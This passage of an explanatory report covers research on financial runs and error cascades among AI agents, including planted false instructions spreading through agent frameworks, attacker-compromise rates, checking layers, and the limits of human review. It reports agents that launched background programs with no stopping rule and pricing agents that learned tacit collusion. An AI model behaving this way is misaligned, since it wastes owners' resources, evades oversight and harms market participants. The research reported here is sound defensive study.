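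The other kind of agent was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy that received the rules in a prompt and decided once. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers used another language model to sort these texts by what each copy predicted the others would do.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
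|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All redeem below 0.5, none above about 0.76, either in between | All redeem below about 0.56, none above | As predicted outside the middle range, split within it |
| θ is the chance that the fund pays at all | No change | Nearly all redeem up to about 0.85 | Hardly any change |
| Each investor sees θ with a small private error | A switch at about 0.57 | Close to theory for tiny errors, too many redemptions for larger ones | Close to theory |

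At the switch point of 0.56, redeeming and staying would be equally good for an investor if every other investor chose between them at random with equal probability. The Q-learning agents had never learned to assume this, but they settled on the same switch point in run after run.

### The hot stove effect

In the second version of the game, the fund pays 2 per unit invested with probability θ, and otherwise defaults and pays nothing to investors who stayed. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way. Although staying at θ = 0.8 is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems and about 1.05 even if all the others do, most of the Q-learning agents redeemed by the end of training.

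Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, a term that Jerker Denrell and James March took from Mark Twain in 2001. Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove never sits on a stove again, not even a cold one. Similarly, a learner that has a bad experience with an option avoids it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct its opinion.

The agents' updating rule produces the effect quite easily. Suppose an agent correctly values staying at 1.6. Each default cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. At θ = 0.8, five consecutive defaults have a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so they are likely to occur at some point in such a long training run. The agent then begins to redeem, receives the safe payoff every time, and stops learning what staying would have earned. Only a random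 choice could correct the estimate, and by the last rounds the agents chose at random less than 1% of the time.

A default also causes losses for every agent that stayed invested, so many agents become pessimistic in the same round. Each agent that leaves then lowers the payoff for the rest. The run can therefore start from a common cause and continue as a cascade, although no agent represents the others in any way.

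The researchers varied the game to find out what the runs depended on. When investors recovered 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the level of θ at which the agents stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only delayed the runs. The runs got worse when redemption was also risky because the fund could run out of cash, and the agents then redeemed even from funds with θ as high as 0.95.

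Agents that kept experimenting would have valued staying more accurately. Anand and colleagues dismiss this as unrealistic because experiments with real funds cost money, but a firm can also train a program on simulated or historical data, where a bad choice wastes only computing time. Trading programs trained this way may be less prone to the hot stove effect than the agents in the game.

### Why identical language models disagreed

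The language-model agents behaved almost the same with and without the risk of default. They compared average payoffs accurately. At θ = 0.55, staying stops being worthwhile once more than 13.3 other investors redeem, and the threshold in the agents' reasoning averaged 13.6.

At θ = 0.55, the 30 copies disagreed about what the others would do, even though they all had the same prompt and the researchers had set the model to give its most predictable answer. Some copies assumed everyone would settle on the outcome that was best for all, and stayed. Others assumed everyone would play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or guarded against the worst case, and these redeemed. The prompt gave no reason to prefer one assumption, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to produce different answers.

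A shared model therefore doesn't guarantee a correlation close to 1. But the copies disagreed only where the theory allows two outcomes. When the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, they all made the same choice, and alarming news could make a fund look clearly weak to all of them at once. A split is risky too, because at θ = 0.55 the investors who stay lose out once 14 others have left.

Private information reduced the disagreement. When each copy saw its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all 30 reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off and worked out where it was. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, presents such private readings as a possible remedy. They make the result easier to predict but don't stop redemptions. In one test at θ = 0.55, the 16 copies with readings below the cut-off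 redeemed and the other 14 stayed.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Fewer copies redeemed when Anand and colleagues removed every mention of funds and investors and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", although the payoffs were identical. They suggest that the training that makes chatbots agreeable and safe also makes them cautious about money. This explanation fits awkwardly with their slides from December 2025, in which they report that risk aversion played no role in the models' reasoning when the experiment included the possibility of default.

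### Runs that develop over several rounds

The language-model agents in the fund game each made one choice without seeing the others' choices. The experiment could therefore show agents reacting similarly to the same facts, but not a cascade.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) let agents respond as the damage built up. In their simulated bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays them first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. Each agent knows its own position and the bank's finances from the previous round. Although nobody instructed the agents to cause trouble, the bank failed in 77% of 35 runs across seven models. In a similar game, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower, who defaulted in 83% of runs.

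Results were better in a crowdfunding game, where 15 backers could each pledge money to a project that needed 14 pledges. The project failed to launch in only 23% of runs. Backers get their money back if a project doesn't launch, so the others lose nothing when one hesitates. A withdrawal from the bank, however, weakens it and gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave.

The bank failed in every run with four of the seven models, and survived in 8 of the 15 runs with the other three. Each run used a single model for all the depositors, so the experiment does not show how a mix of models would have behaved.

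The failure rates are weak evidence of how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose financial conditions near the point where runs become possible. The design may also have turned slight doubts into runs, because each agent gave a probability of withdrawing and the simulator then used that probability to draw the action at random. A depositor that reports a 5% chance in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in twelve rounds, even if it would have answered "stay" each time if asked directly.

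When depositors could form a coalition whose members made binding promises not to withdraw, the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Promises helped if many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. Unpaid promises worked better than paid ones. Across the three games, about 60% of participants joined a coalition early on, while only about 30% accepted early offers of payment.

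### Forced selling by automated advisers

Kohli studied a larger market, in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The simulation starts from the real daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, shuffled in blocks to create new histories. The agents' trades then move the prices. An imbalance of orders four times as large moves the price only twice as far, a pattern also seen in real markets.

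Each agent forms a view of the 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, applies a risk check and trades. In the standard version, the agents hold 5% of the market. Half follow a volatility target, selling shares when prices begin to swing more widely. Three in ten have a drawdown control, halving the client's shareholding after a 15% loss. Clients also consult their agents more often after a big price move. The agents are ordinary rule-following programs. Kohli used the measurements by Ross and colleagues to set how closely the agents' views agree.

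Selling rules of this kind can feed on themselves. If their feedback gain κ is below 1, an initial fall of Δp₀ grows to

Δp₀/(1 − κ)

This is the same formula as for the branching ratio. The value of κ rises with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of their money managed under selling rules, the strength of those rules and the effect of each sale on the price.

In the simulation, κ stayed small because each sale moved the price less than the one before. Kohli also tried a harsher version, in which every agent had selling rules, the price moved in proportion to sales and the agents held up to 20% of the market. Even then, κ reached only about 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%. Most of the damage must therefore have come from many agents selling at once for the same reason, rather than from sales that triggered further sales.

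In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents still pushed the market index down by at least 0.62% when they held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a conventional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing AI agents with earlier programs. But the difference arose because the agents checked daily and traded immediately, so any older program on the same schedule would have shown the same difference.

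Kohli then changed one feature at a time to see what reduced the losses:

| Change | Effect on the worst losses (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (± 5) |
| Views that depend more on each client's circumstances | +6% (± 3) |
| Large random variations added to each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| A limit on the agents' total daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% (± 4) |
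| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (± 6) |
| The last three changes together | −63% (± 4) |

More varied views did not help because views mainly lead agents to move money between shares. An agent that favours one company sells another to buy it, so even a widely shared opinion produces little net selling of the whole market. Risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell across the market at the same time. The best remedy depended on the rule. Varied settings worked well for volatility targets, which all react to the same turbulence, while slower trading worked better for drawdown controls, which trigger large sales all at once.

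This result depends on what the agents hold opinions about. If they all concluded on the same day that clients should sell all their shares, that shared opinion would itself cause market-wide selling. Kohli's own test of false information is consistent with this. A falsely pessimistic signal that reached agents through one provider lowered the index by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of them, and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Having a variety of providers limited the harm from one provider's error, but an error that reached every provider did about the same damage whether agents were concentrated on one provider or spread across several.

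Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added. With 10% of the market, they would have deepened the 39.7% fall in these shares during the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. They would have made the much slower decline of 2008 slightly shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before the low. In most periods the agents were hard to notice, and a regulator watching the market's overall volatility would have missed them, since it rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% even when they held 15% of the market.

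The combined remedy cut the worst losses by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, though all used the same basic model. Kohli, an independent researcher, used Anthropic's Claude to help build the simulation and draft the paper, and released the code so that others can check it.

### From simulations to real markets

The agents in these experiments had far fewer options than real investors. A depositor could stay or withdraw, and a fund investor could hold or redeem a single share. Real investors can also sell part of their holdings, buy protection against a fall, or call the fund manager. The fund game also had no market price, so nobody could profit from other investors' panic.

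The simulations also leave out people who buy when others are forced to sell. The 20 passive investors in the fund game neither redeem nor buy more. Kohli's market represents everyone except the agents only by a formula for how far a sale moves the price. Traders who expected the agents to sell might step in and soften the fall, or sell first and make it worse. Both kinds of trader were present on 6 May 2010, and the E-mini recovered within half an hour.

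Theory alone does not settle whether AI makes markets more stable. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) first found that AI could make markets more or less stable, depending on the severity of the shocks. In a later version, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, they conclude that common data and greater speed make crises faster and more severe. Neither version covers how a particular model would respond to a particular piece of news.

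The mechanisms are more likely than the percentages to carry over to real markets. Any program that learns from its own results and stops experimenting can suffer from the hot stove effect, and risk rules with identical settings will sell at the same time whoever designed them. How often language models would start a run is much less certain, because the rate varied with the model, the prompt and how the researchers recorded decisions.

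On present evidence, not all AI agents would herd more than earlier programs. The Q-learning agents herded almost completely, and in a harmful direction. The language models' decisions varied more when the facts were ambiguous and hardly at all when the facts were clear. An agent that combined a language model with a standard risk rule might reason independently for months and then sell on the same day as all the other agents.

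*Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare language-model fund managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market. According to a BIS project summary, the partners want to identify what makes the agents' decisions correlated, how the correlation changes under stress, and which interventions alter it. They listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

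### How far AI agents trade today

Estimates of AI's role in trading depend heavily on what they count. According to the ECB summary, algorithmic trading based on machine learning already accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Similar figures are usually quoted for all algorithmic trading, so this one may include many programs that don't use machine learning. Most of these programs are not AI agents that plan and act on their own.

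Many small investors now ask chatbots for advice. A March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, cited by Kohli, found that 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, though only 22% used them for decisions about their portfolios. A person usually still places the order, but this may be a weak safeguard. The Luxembourg news outlet Paperjam quotes economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, on "vibe trading", in which investors carry out a chatbot's strategy without examining it critically. Investors who rely on the same model this way could all make similar trades at once, even though a person approves each one.

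Trading by agents without such approval seems to be rare so far. In October 2026, Kohli wrote that data on agents' orders "do not yet exist at scale". The Bank of England also treats such trading mainly as a future possibility. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden discussed how agents could transform markets and payments. The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports that she was worried about agents all responding to the same signal in the same way. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that relying on a human to check every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

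## Errors spreading through networks of language-model agents

In most of the market simulations, agents affected one another through prices, withdrawals or loans. Agents that work together inside a company mostly exchange text, and a false statement can pass from one to the next without anybody intending it.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a company in which one agent processes new employees, another gives them access to computer systems and a third sets up their pay. Suppose the first agent misreads a contract and takes a permanent employee for a temporary contractor:

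1. The hiring agent sends this to the other two, which treat it as a fact about the case.
2. The access agent writes "contractor" in the shared staff record, which does not show where the word came from.
3. The pay agent reads the record and instructs the payroll software to set up a contractor's account.
4. The hiring agent later checks its work against the staff record and the payroll. Both agree with it.

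The company now has three records of one mistake that look like three pieces of evidence. Reid and colleagues warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. The staff record would go wrong even without conformity bias, because each agent only used the record for its normal purpose.

A pay agent can rely on a false claim that someone is a contractor without ever repeating the word "contractor". *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output states the falsehood or if its conclusion depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count. Searching the logs for the false phrase would miss some agents that adopted the claim and include some that rejected it.

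### Messages, shared records and public signals

An error in a direct message reaches only the message's recipients, and the message log records its path. Wang and Saxena found that 10 of the 15 trading designs they reviewed pass free text between agents.

Errors can last much longer in shared tools and data. An agent may read a false entry weeks after somebody has corrected the agent that wrote it, because that correction does not fix the stored copies. Four of the seven trading designs with published code write to long-term memory without checking what they store.

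Public signals, such as news, prices and court filings, reach readers who don't know of one another. News is an input to 14 of the 15 designs. People can also spread errors through these signals. Wang and Saxena point to lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented, which others could quote in good faith in later filings.

Wang and Saxena also showed a fake headline to three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash), which usually responded by selling their whole holding. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, the headline caused a crash in every run. When each agent instead traded on its own schedule, once every one to ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600. The agents saw only the headline's text, so they would presumably have reacted the same way to a newspaper's honest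 mistake.

### A false notice in one agent's instructions

Xie and colleagues introduced an error into teams of agents built with six popular software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, of the kind that gets left in a project's files, in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work. They then counted how many agents adopted the error.

| Shape of the network | Framework | Agents | Average share that adopted the error |
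|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT | 4 | 100% |
| Chain | LangChain | 4 | 89% |
| Star: all work goes through a central agent | LangGraph | 4 | 100% |
| Star | CrewAI | 4 | 100% |
| Mesh: the agents share a group conversation | AutoGen | 3 | 100% |
| Mesh | CAMEL | 3 | 100% |

The error spread through whole teams even when one agent's job was to review the work. A reviewer that sees only the other agents' output cannot discover that a data source has moved, because all of that output is consistent with the old notice.

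In the two star networks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error introduced in the central agent reached every agent, but one introduced in an outer agent reached only 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because it could spread further only if the central agent accepted it.

These figures measure how far an accepted error travels, but not how often agents accept one. An agent has good reason to trust its own instructions, but in separate trials Xie and colleagues inserted a plainly worded false claim into the ordinary messages instead. The claim reached the final product in at most about 12% of runs, except when MetaGPT worked on multi-step mathematics problems, where it did so in 47%. Unlike innocent mistakes, some other claims were deliberately disguised, and these got through far more often.

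### Errors that shrink along the chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors mostly faded. Their main experiment tracked errors the models made on their own, rather than planted ones. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version.

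The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In the three-agent chains the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. They also matched claims between one answer and the next:

| What happened at the next agent | Share of claims followed |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35% |
| Weakened | 19% |
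| Deleted | 11% |
| Passed on unchanged | 21% |
| Made worse | 7% |

(In the remaining cases, the next agent changed the meaning of a claim or spoiled one that had been right.)

The fall in the score overstates how much the agents corrected each other. The averages by model and by position in the chain are identical to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 must always have written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama may have made fewer unsupported claims whatever its position. Further trials put the models in other orders, and GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. Writing last therefore seems to have cut its score by about a fifth, compared with a fall of more than a third in the headline result. The agents also removed some correct material, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

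The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Any of the three models can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but not a claim about where a particular company keeps its data. Errors about widely known facts may therefore fade as more agents read them, while errors about local facts (a customer's address, a file's location, a colleague's decision) survive. Agents working in companies deal mostly with local facts, so the more worrying result is probably the better guide for them.

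### What a checking agent adds

Xie and colleagues also built a checking layer that intercepts each message and splits it into claims. It blocks those that contradict what it has already confirmed and can look up the uncertain ones. They compared it with self-review, in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it. For a plainly worded false claim, these are the shares of runs in which it reached the final product, with the first column averaged over three kinds of task:

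| Framework | No check | Self-review | Checking layer, strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 21% | 18% | 0% |
| AutoGen (mesh) | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| LangGraph (star) | 7% | 27% | 8% |

The unchecked runs were a separate set of trials, so the comparison is rough. But self-review helped little where it was most needed, presumably because an agent that has accepted a claim tends to accept it again when rereading it. The checking layer eliminated the problem in MetaGPT and made no visible difference in LangGraph.

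The layer was more useful against disguised claims. Across all trials, including those with disguised claims, 94% of runs with the strictest setting ended without the false claim, compared with 32% for self-review. A usable result took an average of 218 seconds instead of 92 and required about 4.5 times as much text processing. The layer looked up uncertain claims in a knowledge base that the researchers had built. It would give less protection to a company whose only record of a fact is wrong.

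Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. When somebody intervened at the second step, an average of 1.0 rounds of work already contained the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth step. This is weaker support than it appears, because a later intervention naturally leaves more time for affected work to accumulate. It shows that a late correction leaves more to clean up, but not that agents resist it.

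### Agents that keep answering one another

Agents can waste resources together even when none of them makes a false statement. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports an accidental loop in which agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and shut one down.

The researchers then made four attempts to provoke such a loop over Discord, a group chat service. In one attempt, someone other than its owner asked an agent called Ash to contact another agent and compare notes on their recent projects. Not every attempt produced an endless conversation, but all used far more computing than the task warranted. Ash once handed the job to two background programs, a monitor and an updater, neither of which had a condition for stopping, and announced that the set-up was complete.

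If each message prompts exactly one reply, the branching ratio is 1 and the exchange neither grows nor dies out. The models that Jamshidi and colleagues tested took about 10 seconds per answer on average. At that pace, two agents left alone for eight hours would exchange nearly 3,000 messages. If three agents each answer every message from the others, the ratio is 2. The tenth round would then contain about 1,000 messages and arrive within two minutes, provided nothing limited how many replies an agent could write at once.

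People usually end such an exchange when they have nothing left to say, but an agent that must respond to every message needs an explicit stopping rule, such as a maximum number of replies or a spending limit. The owner stopped the accidental loop because they were watching it. The background programs could have run unnoticed for much longer because they produced no visible conversation.

### The outbreak threshold

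Wang and Saxena use a branching process, a standard model of epidemics, to work out when trouble in one agent can spread without limit. It has two main variables. The fan-out, k, is the number of agents that read each message. The other variable, p, is the probability that a reader both accepts the harmful content and passes it on. The branching ratio, which they call R, is then

R = k × p

Let q be the probability that the spread from one agent eventually dies out. A reader either passes nothing on, with probability 1 − p, or passes the content on and sees its own branch die out later, with probability p × q. All k branches have to end, so

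q = (1 − p + p·q)ᵏ

The smallest solution between 0 and 1 is q, and the chance of an outbreak that never ends is 1 − q. That chance is zero unless R is greater than 1.

Wang and Saxena have in mind agents that an attacker has compromised. They take p from tests of how often models followed planted instructions. The most resistant model in one such test, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 10.7% of the time, which gives these results:

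| Readers per message (k) | R | Chance of an unending outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 14% |
| 20 | 2.14 | 85% |

With five readers per agent, an error reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.54), or about 2.2, agents, including the first, before dying out. With 20 readers per agent, it has an 85% chance of spreading indefinitely. Most of the remaining 15% is the roughly 10% chance that none of the first 20 readers passes it on.

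Making agents ten times harder to mislead does not reduce the spread of errors if the same update gives each message ten times as many readers. In StockAgent, one of the reviewed designs, every agent reads every forum post, so k grows with the number of agents. Even at 10.7%, such a forum crosses the threshold once it has more than ten agents.

### What carries over to innocent mistakes

Multiplying the number of readers by the probability of acceptance, p, can be done for any content, but the value of p for planted instructions does not apply to innocent mistakes. A planted instruction works only if the reader obeys it, whereas the reader only has to believe a mistake. Belief is probably easier to obtain, but an ordinary mistake contains nothing that makes the reader repeat it, so it spreads only if the next piece of work happens to depend on it.

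In a study by Jamshidi and colleagues, agents passed on 21% of the claims unchanged and made 7% worse, which gives a crude estimate of nearly 0.3 for p. In a chain, where each answer has one new reader, R would also be nearly 0.3 and errors would soon fade. With four readers per message, R would be just above 1. For a local fact that readers cannot check, p could be much higher.

Staying below the threshold also does little to protect a small team. In a one-way chain, R cannot exceed 1 because each agent has only one reader. When Xie and colleagues passed a meaningless codeword along five agents, they estimated a 0.92 probability that it would be passed on at each step. At that rate, an error would reach an average of 12 or 13 agents before dying out, which is more than most chains have.

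The model assumes that readers decide independently, but agents built on the same language model may all accept an error or all reject it. In the extreme case, the 20 readers of any message always respond alike. R remains 2.14, but the chance of an unending outbreak drops from 85% to about 9%, because nine times out of ten every reader rejects the error at the first step. The outbreaks that still occur are far more abrupt.

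Wang and Saxena also assume that each agent sees the content only once, as in a network shaped like a tree. Agents that share a record or a group chat see it repeatedly, so an error can come back to them looking like confirmation. Xie and colleagues use a formula that allows for repetition. If a message from one other agent persuades an agent with probability b, then messages from n other agents persuade it with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. They estimated b at 0.37 for a mesh, so messages from three agents would succeed 75% of the time. The formula treats the three messages as independent attempts, although they may all stem from the same mistake.

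### How common such cascades are

Many of the reported failure rates for agent teams count failed tasks, so high rates do not show that cascades are already common. A team can fail because one agent misinterpreted its role, without any error passing to another agent. Xie and colleagues summarise one large study that analysed more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

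Establishing that a cascade occurred requires identifying a first error, showing that later agents relied on it, and getting a better result when someone repeats the work without it. A failure rate alone does not meet any of these conditions. Experiments that deliberately introduce an error meet the first two by design and can meet the third, but they provide little evidence of how often such errors arise in ordinary work.

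There is little evidence from outside laboratories. The OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, an automatically generated entry in an incident monitor, covers recent research on the risk that interacting agents will destroy systems and exhaust resources. It classes this as a hazard rather than an incident because the harm had appeared in tests or remained possible. Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how groups of agents fail.

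The scarcity of cases does not show that networks of agents are safe, since companies still have few of them. Some cascades may also have gone unrecognised. A wrong entry in a staff record looks like an ordinary clerical error unless somebody traces it back through several agents.

### Seconds per step, thousands of messages

Agents that exchange text are slow by market standards. Knight Capital's faulty router made about 1,500 trades a second. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues ran, a single answer took between 5 seconds with GPT-5.3 and 15 seconds with Llama 3 70B, and three agents together took about 33 seconds. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, in which several agents debate before they trade, at more than four minutes per decision.

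People don't always have enough time to respond. At R = 2.14, an error that starts with one agent reaches a thousand new agents per round after about nine rounds. That takes a minute and a half if each round lasts 10 seconds, or a little over half an hour if each lasts four minutes. Real spread would often be slower, because an agent reads a record only when a task requires it.

The volume of text will probably overwhelm reviewers before its speed does. An agent that writes an answer every 10.5 seconds produces about 340 an hour. A reviewer who spends one minute on each can read 60, so one busy agent would need almost six reviewers, and 100 agents would need more than 500. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of such systems can reach its limit before people can intervene. Reviewers also grow less alert when nearly everything they read is correct. Wang and Saxena remark that someone who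 approves a hundred good drafts a day is poorly placed to spot a bad one.

A company can have people read a random sample of messages, but this finds large cascades more reliably than small ones. If reviewers read 1% of messages, they have a 2% chance of seeing an error that appears in two messages and a 63% chance of seeing one that has already spread to a hundred. They must also recognise the error as false, which they can do only by checking something outside the network, such as an employee's original contract.

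## Telling a cascade from manipulation, collusion or attack

An accident and a deliberate act can look identical from outside. In the example of the new employee, one agent wrote "contractor" in a staff record by mistake and other agents relied on it. Somebody who wanted to cut that employee's pay could have written the same word on purpose, and the other agents would have passed it on in the same way.

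Intent can enter a cascade at three places:

- Trigger: somebody sets off the cascade on purpose.
- Transmission: a system in the chain acts because of the effect it expects to have on what the others do. This is strategic intent.
- Exploitation: somebody profits from a cascade that is already under way, or steers it.

Intent at one of these places is not evidence of intent at the other two. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 was an accident, but on the same day the US government's cybersecurity agency warned that criminals were using the confusion to send fraudulent emails. In April 2013, a deliberate trigger led to selling that nobody had organised.

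### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. New York time, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value on paper. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within a few minutes. A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility.

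The hackers may not have been thinking of share prices, since the group had taken over other news accounts for propaganda. The speed of the fall suggests that programs did much of the selling, and some firms' software scanned Twitter for alarming words. But two minutes is also long enough for a person to read a tweet and sell.

A trader who believed the tweet had a reason to sell regardless of what other traders did. So the selling was an accidental cascade, even though someone had started it with a lie.

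### A test for transmission

To find strategic intent in the transmission, it helps to ask whether each system would have acted the same way if it had expected no effect on the others. If so, it was not trying to influence them. If not, influence was at least part of its reason for acting.

Predicting other people's behaviour is different from trying to change it. A depositor who withdraws because she expects a bank run would still withdraw if nobody could see her do it. A run can therefore be a pure panic even when every depositor in it is trying to predict what the others will do.

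Strategic intent does not always do harm. In the simulated bank runs that Fu and colleagues studied, some depositors tried to influence the others by promising not to withdraw, and their promises helped save the bank.

| Case | Same action if no effect on others was expected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The book about flies | Yes | Each program multiplied the other's price by a fixed number |
| Selling program, 6 May 2010 | Yes | The company wanted a hedge and would have got a better price if nobody had reacted |
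| Arbitrageurs and share dealers, 6 May 2010 | Yes | They were closing price gaps or protecting themselves |
| High-frequency traders, 6 May 2010 | Unclear | The trade records leave out cancelled orders |
| Sub-second price jumps | Unclear | The data do not identify the traders |
| Knight Capital | Yes | The router never received its signal to stop |
| AWS, Google and Microsoft outages | Yes | The automation followed fixed rules |
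| Simulated fund and bank runs | Mostly yes | Investors feared losses, but some depositors made promises to reassure others |
| Errors in agents' messages | Unclear as worded | Every message is meant to affect its reader |

For messages, it is better to ask whether the content depends on how the sender expects the reader to react. An agent that writes "contractor" because it misread a contract would use that word whatever reaction it expected, while an agent seeking a particular reaction would change the word if it expected another to work better.

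Programs that learn by trial and error are harder to judge because they may contain no explicit expectation to inspect. A researcher can train a second copy on recorded prices, which don't respond to its actions, and compare its behaviour with the original's. An investigator who has only the market's prices can't make this comparison.

### Navinder Sarao and the crash of 2010

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport. The CFTC (2015) alleged that from June 2009 he had schemed to build an automated system for manipulating the E-mini's price. The system placed large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. Other traders who see many waiting sell orders may lower their own prices because they expect the price to fall.

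According to NDTV, Sarao admitted in his plea agreement that when the market reacted, he frequently made genuine trades, buying at artificially low prices or selling at artificially high ones. His is the clearest case under the test, because an order that its sender intends to cancel is useful only for its effect on others. He would have had no reason to place such an order if he had expected it to have no effect.

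Fortune's *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015) reported that US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao in April 2015 with wire fraud, commodities fraud and manipulation. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, becoming the second person convicted of criminally spoofing US futures markets, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). A civil court ordered him to pay $38.6 million. He also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on several days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time already served in jail and a year of home confinement.

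The argument that Sarao caused the crash depends on the size of his false orders. By the court's figures, reported in Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*, his orders that day put $170 million to more than $200 million of selling pressure on the market and made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders. At the upper end, more than a quarter of the supply that other traders could see was false, which could have frightened buyers who were already nervous that afternoon.

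Several facts count against it:

- Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time. The steep fall began at about 2:41 and reached its low at 2:45:28. Removing a large block of sell orders should have eased the pressure.
- Only 81 contracts traded, against the 75,000 that the fund company's program sold.
- He used similar methods on many other days, and the market did not crash.

Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who studied the crash in detail, considered it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused it. When the CFTC (2015) announced the charges, it alleged only that his conduct "contributed to the market conditions" behind the crash. His guilty plea adds little evidence that he caused it, because spoofing and wire fraud are crimes whether or not a crash follows.

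Sarao's false orders may still have contributed indirectly, if some buyers left because of them earlier in the afternoon and did not come back within a minute of their removal. But buy orders had been thinning out since the morning, and nobody has separated his share of that decline from the rest. He was probably a minor contributor. He intended small distortions that he could trade on, and nothing in the charges suggests that he was aiming for a crash.

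### Herding and tacit collusion

Programs that raise or lower their prices together may be following the same signal or colluding. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without any agreement because each has found that a price cut makes its rivals cut theirs.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns €150 on the first day. If its rival then matches the lower price for a week, both earn €60 a day. Over the eight days, the station that cut its price earns €570 instead of €800. If the rival never reacted, undercutting would earn €150 every day. A station that keeps its price high only because it expects its rival to match a cut would therefore undercut if it expected no reaction.

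In a 2020 study, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to collude. They let Q-learning agents set prices for competing products over many rounds. The agents could see previous prices but had no other way to communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They settled well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other responded with a cut that made the first one unprofitable, a punishment that herding would not produce. Over the following rounds, both returned to the high price.

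Evidence from real markets is less direct. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station changed its prices. In the 2020 version of their study, stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after adoption.

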